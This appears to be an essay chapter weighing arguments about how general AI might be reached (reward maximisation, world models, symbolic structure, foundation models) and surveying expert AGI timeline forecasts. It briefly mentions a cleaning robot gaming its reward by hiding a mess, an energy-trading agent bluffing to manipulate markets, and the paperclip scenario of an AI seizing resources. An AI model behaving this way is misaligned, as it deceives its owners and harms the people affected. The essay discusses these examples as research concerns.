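Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward will produce abilities that nobody rewarded directly. This is a stronger claim than that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it, for example by rewarding an agent each time it identifies an object correctly. An agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects might learn to find beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble-collecting company. They point to AlphaZero, whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings, local fights and the balance between attack and defence without a separate objective for each. They acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world.

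Whether a rich world makes an ability useful also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector can either pick up one pebble per step on a beach forever, or spend 1,000 steps learning to run a quarry that then yields 100 pebbles per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the beach is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The quarry is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100 × 100, or about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay on the beach and never learn to run the quarry. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the beach is worth 10,000 and the quarry about 905,000.

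Even an agent that looks far ahead has to discover the quarry first. While it learns, it gets less reward than it would on the beach, so its rewards give it no reason to continue. This early loss of reward is the main objection to the claim that a strong enough learner will find the abilities it needs. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful agents will succeed in practice, but they offer no guarantee of sample efficiency and accept that learning would fail in some artificial environments.

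"Reward Is Enough" argues that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can also learn by estimating the value of each situation, predicting what it will observe, and watching other agents. Experiments with UNREAL and EfficientZero support this, since both agents learned much faster with added prediction tasks. But prediction supplied much of the information these agents learned from, so reward was enough as their goal but not as their only learning signal.

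Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge has to come before experience. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, so evolution must have supplied that knowledge. The researchers treat reproductive success as one possible reward, which makes evolution part of their evidence. But evolution took billions of years and immense numbers of animals. Engineers need a shortcut, and the most successful one so far has been to start from what people have written.

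### What a single number leaves out

*Reward is enough* assumes that a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that maximising one number could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and a basic use of language. But animals have several drives at once, and these work on different timescales. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

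Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent a weighted combination of goals. Such a sum can't pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose a self-driving taxi can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Total with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever the weight, either the fast or the cautious policy scores at least 5, so the balanced policy never scores highest. An owner who wants a taxi that is neither dangerous nor useless would still choose the balanced one.

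The designer can avoid this problem by making the reward at the end of a trip the lower of the two scores, so that the policies earn 0, 0 and 4. The problem in this case therefore comes from adding weighted scores rather than from using a single number. But no single scale can represent a strict priority, in which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed.

Vamplew and colleagues also make a more practical argument. An agent that receives separate scores for speed and safety can learn about both and switch to a new balance between them almost at once. If it receives only the total, it cannot separate the two, so it has to learn again when the balance changes.

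They also consider it dangerous to build a powerful agent with one goal. The pebble collector reminds them of a well-known thought experiment in which an AI enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues suggest rewarding a kitchen robot for cleanliness, perhaps as judged by occasional human inspection, but *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes how a cleaning robot might exploit such a reward by hiding a mess instead of clearing it up. These are reasons not to build such an agent, but they don't show that reward would fail to make it intelligent.

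### A task that no standard reward can express

The standard kind of reward in RL is a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. One of their examples needs only two states and two actions.

Imagine an agent that moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Its task is to press a different colour in each room, and it doesn't matter which colour goes with which room. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards in the second. For each round trip, the four possible policies earn:

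acceptable: R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂

unacceptable: R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂

The two acceptable totals add up to R₁ + B₁ + R₂ + B₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers the designer picks, the acceptable policies can't each earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it scales the second room's rewards by the same factor in every case.

The designer could still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding red in the first room and blue in the second. But no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than all others. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also found an efficient method that either constructs a reward for a task or shows that none exists.

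A little memory solves the button task. If the agent's observation includes the last button it pressed, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever it changes colour. Abel also worked on a more general reply. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. Four of their five conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice:

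- The designer can compare any two outcomes, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- The preferences do not run in a circle.
- A preference between two options stays the same if both carry the same added chance of a third.
- For any middling outcome, some gamble between a better and a worse one is equally good.

The remaining condition concerns time. Together with the others, it means that the value of a sequence of steps has the form

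value = reward for the first step + γ × value of the rest

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on the first step. The first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. The button task requires a reversal, because blue is better after red and red is better after blue.

Some attitudes to risk break the same condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. If it always takes 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first result, its total is exactly 1. A designer who scores each strategy by subtracting more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second, which the agent can follow only by remembering the first result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other tasks that a Markov reward may be unable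 to express, including those with several objectives.

These proofs concern the *reward hypothesis*, Sutton's older idea that rewards can represent all goals. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own claim that pursuing any one of many rewards could produce intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might need great intelligence in a rich world, even if no Markov reward could express some other goal. Abel's result therefore matters more for controlling what an agent does than for whether it can become intelligent.

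The claim that intelligence serves to maximise reward is hard to refute, because almost any behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward. The conjecture about learning is easier to test, because it would look wrong if agents that started from random weights kept learning only narrow skills even as designers gave them richer worlds and far more experience.

### Moving beyond human data

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI needs a source of data that improves as the agent does. An agent's own experience improves in this way because a better agent reaches situations that a worse one never would. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect experience to "dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". They envisage agents that act directly on their surroundings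 and learn over long periods instead of in short conversations. The agents' rewards would come from the effects of their actions, and they would not have to reason as humans do.

Those who argue against relying on human data believe it limits what a system can discover. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers large language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. *Reward is enough* had already argued that a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain everything one would need to do to build a nut harvester.

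Systems that start from human text have nevertheless kept improving and making discoveries, so human data does not set a fixed limit on what a system can find. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof for about six weeks. That summer they had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra.

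A defender of Silver's view can reply that such systems no longer learn only from text, because they are now trained with RL after pretraining. The discoveries refute the claim that a system built on human knowledge cannot go beyond that knowledge, but learning from experience may be what allowed these systems to do so.

The other premise is that the world will supply suitable rewards. Games and formal proofs do, because a program can reject every mistake immediately and no one gets hurt. Elsewhere, a reward can be accurate but uninformative. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching and rewarded only for a correct final answer. Its performance levelled off after about 2,000 steps, below that of a smaller published agent. The reward contained no information about when to search again or how to improve a weak query. This was one project, and other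 training choices may have contributed to the plateau.

Outside a computer, rewards can also be slow and dangerous to collect. An agent that advises patients might be rewarded for their health three months later. To compare eight pieces of advice, as DeepSeek's method compares eight answers, it would need eight similar patients and three months, and some patients would receive bad advice. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of agents that trade green energy for households. Such an agent might earn more money by bluffing, but its owners and regulators would not want it to manipulate the market.

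Silver and colleagues suggested in 2021 that people could provide feedback when a goal is hard to define. Such feedback makes RL possible for more tasks. But to fit the later essay, people would have to judge an action by its consequences, which take time to appear, rather than by how good it looks beforehand.

Silver has left DeepMind to pursue this approach at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. The size of the investment is not evidence that Silver's view is right.

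If a model trained only to predict human text made discoveries as important as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that would be strong evidence against Silver's argument. Today's leading models can't be used to test this, because they are also trained with reinforcement learning.

### Learning about the physical world by watching

Yann LeCun also thinks that human text is not enough, but his alternative relies more on prediction than on reward. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. He argues that a system needs to know how the physical world behaves to act competently in it, and that text leaves most of this out. He concludes that the system must learn this by predicting sensory data. His JEPA designs do so by predicting representations instead of pixels.

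Text leaves out physical details. A sentence about a cup sliding off a wet table doesn't give the cup's speed, its weight or the angle at which a hand could catch it. But text contains some useful physical knowledge, such as what SIMA 2 learned from it about axes and campfires. Vision-language-action models also draw on text, but they need pictures and recordings of robot movements too, so their success doesn't show that text alone is enough.

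There is less evidence for LeCun's proposal than for his criticism. V-JEPA 2 has completed only short, simple tasks, and LeWM made accurate short-range predictions but earned little reward. Learning to predict sensory data may be necessary for physical skill, but so far it has not produced a robot that can do ordinary housework.

LeCun returned to this gap in November 2026. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk had responded to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, without naming the model he meant. LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving (driving without human help in all conditions). He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior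 training.

NDTV quotes another user's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair objection to the figure of 20 hours, but it doesn't remove the gap. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 100,000 hours of experience by the age of 17, which is a ten-thousandth of a billion hours. The reply also partly supports LeCun's argument, because much of that experience came from watching and moving, not from reading.

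Another user objected that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. This could be true even if LeCun is right about level 5, since a car can drive better than people on the roads where it operates without being able to drive everywhere. A third compared his post to the 2024 jokes about ChatGPT being unable to count the letters in "strawberry". The comparison is a reason not to assume that a current weakness is permanent, but it doesn't show how anyone will overcome this one.

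Driving is also an awkward example for LeCun's argument. Self-driving cars learn largely from cameras and other sensors, not from text, so their slow progress is weak evidence about the limits of language models. It suggests that a huge amount of sensory data is not enough by itself. LeCun's supporters could answer that the training method also matters.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as writing that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other areas, where he thinks models needed specialised knowledge, context and know-how. LeCun could accept part of this, because he thinks text cannot supply physical know-how. But Wang also infers from the proof's difficulty that models have surpassed the intellectual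 demands of nearly every major human field. That inference assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines, which household robots give reason to doubt.

LeCun would be wrong about the need to learn from sensory prediction if a robot controlled by a language model could do unfamiliar housework as well as a person after only a little physical practice. This result would count against him only if the model had gotten most of its knowledge from text, because a model also trained on large amounts of video might have learned what LeCun says it needs.

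### Rules that designers build in

Gary Marcus argues that general intelligence requires symbolic structure, such as variables and rules that apply to anything a variable can stand for. He thinks networks trained on examples don't reliably learn such rules, and concludes that designers should build in the machinery for handling symbols.

He has long used the example of a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Suppose it trains only on even numbers, such as 1010 and 0110, which all end in 0. A person who has seen these examples would copy 0111 correctly, but a standard network outputs 0110 because always giving 0 as the last digit fitted its training data perfectly. It has learned what to do at each position separately instead of a rule for copying any digit.

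A designer can correct this by making the network use the same weights for every digit, as a convolutional network does across a picture. That is built-in structure, but without symbols or explicit rules. The example therefore supports Marcus's criticism of unstructured networks better than his remedy. KataGo's trouble with rings raises the same question on a larger scale, because training on many examples did not give it a rule that worked for every ring.

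Sutton has long argued against building human knowledge into AI systems. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises his 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. He wrote that designers tend to put their own intuitions into programs, but that the biggest advances have come from methods that use massive computation and little built-in knowledge. This generalisation from the field's history doesn't prove that the pattern will continue. It also doesn't rule out all built-in structure, since even AlphaZero had a tree search that people designed.

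Marcus welcomed Astra's notes from ARC-AGI-3 as vindication, and they are evidence that symbols help. But Astra invented its own shorthand, which suggests that a network can learn to use symbols without the machinery Marcus wants to build in. The mathematical proofs support a different kind of hybrid, in which Lean, whose rules people wrote by hand, stays outside the network and can reject its mistakes.

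Marcus's case would be much weaker if a network without built-in symbolic parts or an outside checker could learn a new rule from a few examples and apply it reliably. The test would have to include cases very different from those examples, preferably ones chosen to make the network fail.

### Large models with something added

Demis Hassabis partly agrees with several of these views. He told Kantrowitz he is sure that large pretrained models, which he calls foundation models, will be a key component of AGI, but he considers it an open question whether they will be the only one. He rejects LeCun's description of them as a dead end and says researchers can still get more out of existing designs and data.

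His other premise is that today's models lack some important abilities. Besides continual learning, he lists better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He says the brain stores what matters instead of everything, and a more efficient system would do the same. He accepts that scaling up existing methods might supply these abilities, but when pressed, he said that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs.

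The progress of foundation models supports Hassabis's confidence that they will be useful, but it doesn't show that they are necessary, since people develop general intelligence without first processing trillions of words. He could answer that evolution gave the human brain a head start and that engineers need a substitute. But the substitute might be a different kind of pretraining, or a long period of learning in simulated worlds, as Silver would prefer.

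Hassabis's "one or two" is also a judgement rather than a calculation. One new method might solve several of the problems on his list, or each problem might need its own. DeepMind is working on both scaling and new designs, which is a sensible response to this uncertainty but doesn't commit Hassabis to either answer.

He also sets a higher standard than most tests given to AI systems. In his view, AGI must have physical skill and be capable of the highest human creativity, such as producing a new theory of physics comparable to general relativity or a new genre of art. He doesn't think solving a conjecture is enough, because he considers it much harder to come up with a breakthrough conjecture. He said this in January 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but both proofs answered questions that people had asked long before.

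He would be wrong that foundation models are necessary if an agent reached general intelligence from its own experience without a large pretrained model. He would also be wrong that extra breakthroughs are necessary if a larger version of an existing model started to learn continually and plan over long periods without any new method.

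## How far away experts think human-level intelligence is

Hassabis thinks AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, and nobody knows when a breakthrough will come. Experts still give dates, with some saying AGI already exists and others putting it decades away. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about AI, but two people with the same view of the technology can also give very different dates because they answered different questions or answered in different years.

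### What the surveys asked

AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

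That figure is weak evidence that AGI is far away, though commentators often cite it for that purpose. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. The question also included no date, and a researcher who thinks scaling won't be enough may still expect a new method soon.

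Some researchers seem to think both that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 54 respondents (52.4%) said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. But 23 said AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five years, for a total of 68. Since 54 and 68 add up to 122, at least 19 people must be in both groups. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the whole field.

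Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when they expect human-level intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest survey, published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024. The group emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked when there would be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

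The group also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports the earlier answers.

| Survey answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

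An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet asking about occupations instead of tasks pushed the answer back by 56 years. That is about three times the 19 years by which eight years of progress in AI brought the median for tasks forward. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the answers for tasks and occupations differ so much, though the definitions and the wording may contribute.

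### An 80% chance and a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

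The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this does happen before 2100, the median estimate of when was 2050. Because that estimate is conditional, its probabilities have to be multiplied by 0.8 to get the overall chances, which puts the chance by 2050 at about 40% rather than 50%.

| Date | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
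|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

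Because of the wording, panelists have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to accept it should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the panel's use of questions about what other panelists will say. One reader replied that researchers often use such questions because people may be more honest when they don't have to state their own view. That may be true, but it doesn't help convert the answer into a date for the technology.

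In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts agreed, each would still give a wide range of dates.

### Easier and harder targets

The institute's panel gave a later date than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, even though it answered more than a year after them and its definition leaves out physical work. AI Impacts asked about every task, a standard that should take longer to reach. The surveys asked different people and used different wording, so we can't tell from them how much difference physical skill makes.

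Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where the public predicts future events, do place weaker AI before stronger AI, as expected. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system's requirements include passing a conversation test and a school mathematics exam, and exploring Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DQN scored nothing, after less than 100 hours of play. The stronger system would also need the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The tests differ in other ways too, so physical skill accounts for only part of the four-year difference.

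The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI's report argues that agents in the real world need a body to become truly intelligent, but it finds no intrinsic obstacle to building robots that perform at a human level. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on this topic thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but people interested in robots were probably more likely to answer them.

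Experts can also agree but give different dates because they define AGI differently. Shane Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

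At a summit in February 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to eight years away, or between 2031 and 2034, Observer reports. This is later than Legg's date, but Hassabis's idea of AGI includes the highest human creativity, so it is closer to Legg's full AGI. Counting from 2028, Legg's full AGI would arrive in the same period. The two forecasts aren't fully comparable, because Hassabis also requires physical skill and didn't attach a probability to his range.

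Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind when he gave that estimate. Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him in August 2026 and has said that AGI remains the company's guiding ambition, according to Mathur's (2026) *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

The heads of two rival companies expect AGI sooner than Hassabis does. Observer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested it could arrive by the end of the decade, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it may come earlier.

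### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era". He suggested that people might look back on this period as the time AGI was created, and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then said that "AGI has arrived", according to the AGI Society, which quotes both men.

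Gary Marcus, who denies that Astra is AGI, answered Huang by citing the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. His standard is demanding, but anyone can check whether a system meets it. Huang has not said what would count against his claim, so it can't yet be tested. In the Cybernews survey a month later, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI existed, so the view is not confined to company executives, though most researchers in the survey disagreed.

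Nvidia sells the chips used to train these models, and OpenAI sells access to Astra. Both companies gain if customers and investors believe that AGI is here. LeCun and Silver, who are critics of language models, also have money at stake because they have founded companies to pursue other approaches. These interests are a reason to give more weight to claims that outsiders can test, though they don't show that any of them is wrong.

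Similar differences appear among researchers who don't speak for a company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI research and so speed up their own progress. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to join these companies, or they may have seen results there that outsiders haven't.

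The surveys mostly reflect the views of academics. Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents were academics, and AI Impacts thinks its sample probably had too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues where it found people to survey. Karger and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of predictions by the heads of AI companies.

Outsiders may also discount a company's claims about itself until someone independent confirms them. In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a report based on work inside Anthropic, and many forecasters then shortened their estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

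Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028. Full automation of AI research would not count as AGI under most definitions, because a system could do all the work of an AI laboratory and still be unable to care for a patient.

### Old answers to a moving question

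The three larger surveys came before Astra and the proofs of autumn 2026. The AI Impacts answers were over 18 months old when the group published them. They also came before DeepSeek published R1 and before any AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so we can't assume that the same people would still say 2042.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds that every group now expects AGI sooner than it did before, although none seems especially reliable. In 2022, superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In 2026, they gave a 40% chance (half of 80%) that most of a panel would agree it existed by 2047. The two questions use different judges and standards, so the increase may only partly reflect a change of mind.

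The apparent size of the trend also depends on its starting point. In a 2012–2013 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machines between about 2040 and 2050, which is close to the latest results from AI Impacts and the forecasting panel. But the survey's definition was easier to meet, because machines only had to match a typical person in most human professions. An expert who gave the same date today for a harder target would be more optimistic about AI than one who gave it then.

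### Which forecasts have come due

AI researchers have a history of making overly optimistic predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. According to AAAI's report, the field went through several "winters", periods of disappointment that followed excessive promises, and many researchers then avoided speculating about the future.

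On specific tasks, more recent forecasts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. When AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player, in 2015, many people had expected this to take at least another decade. In mathematics, the median expert in Karger and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

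A forecast of 60% by 2040 isn't wrong just because the event came early. But if the experts thought it equally likely in each of the 15 years, given that it hadn't happened yet, the yearly chance would be

1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 0.059

or about 6%. On that assumption, they would have given little chance to a solution by the end of 2026. The Clay Institute has not yet accepted either proof, though the independent checks of the Riemann proof are strong evidence that at least one problem has fallen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, which should make it easier for people to study.

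The panel also underestimated progress on software tasks. METR measures an AI's *time horizon* by how long the tasks it can complete take human experts. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise from 1.5 hours was 84% of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

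Yet the panel's view of AI's wider effects has changed only a little. Members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, and the average among experts who took part both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

These early results come from Go, mathematics and software, where a program can check much of the work. We can't infer from them whether experts' forecasts for housework, nursing or management are also too late. A panelist could have expected the Riemann proof in 2026 and still have forecast AGI for 2050.

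Forecasters who expected very fast progress have had trouble too. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion begins in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to 2028, but the group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast spreads some probability over many later years.

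The group then moved its dates later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario".

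By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the coding milestone as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The title of the group's November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In about a year and a half, the group's forecast had moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back. The group was right to respond to new evidence, but its forecasts have changed so much that any single date deserves little weight.

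Several other forecasts can be checked soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave each of several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. These included an AI building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. They also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

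Legg also gives AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he has hardly changed that date. *Shane Legg's Vision* (Losey, 2023) reports that he was already reaffirming an earlier forecast when he said this. With even odds, if 2028 passes without even minimal AGI, that alone won't show that he was wrong.
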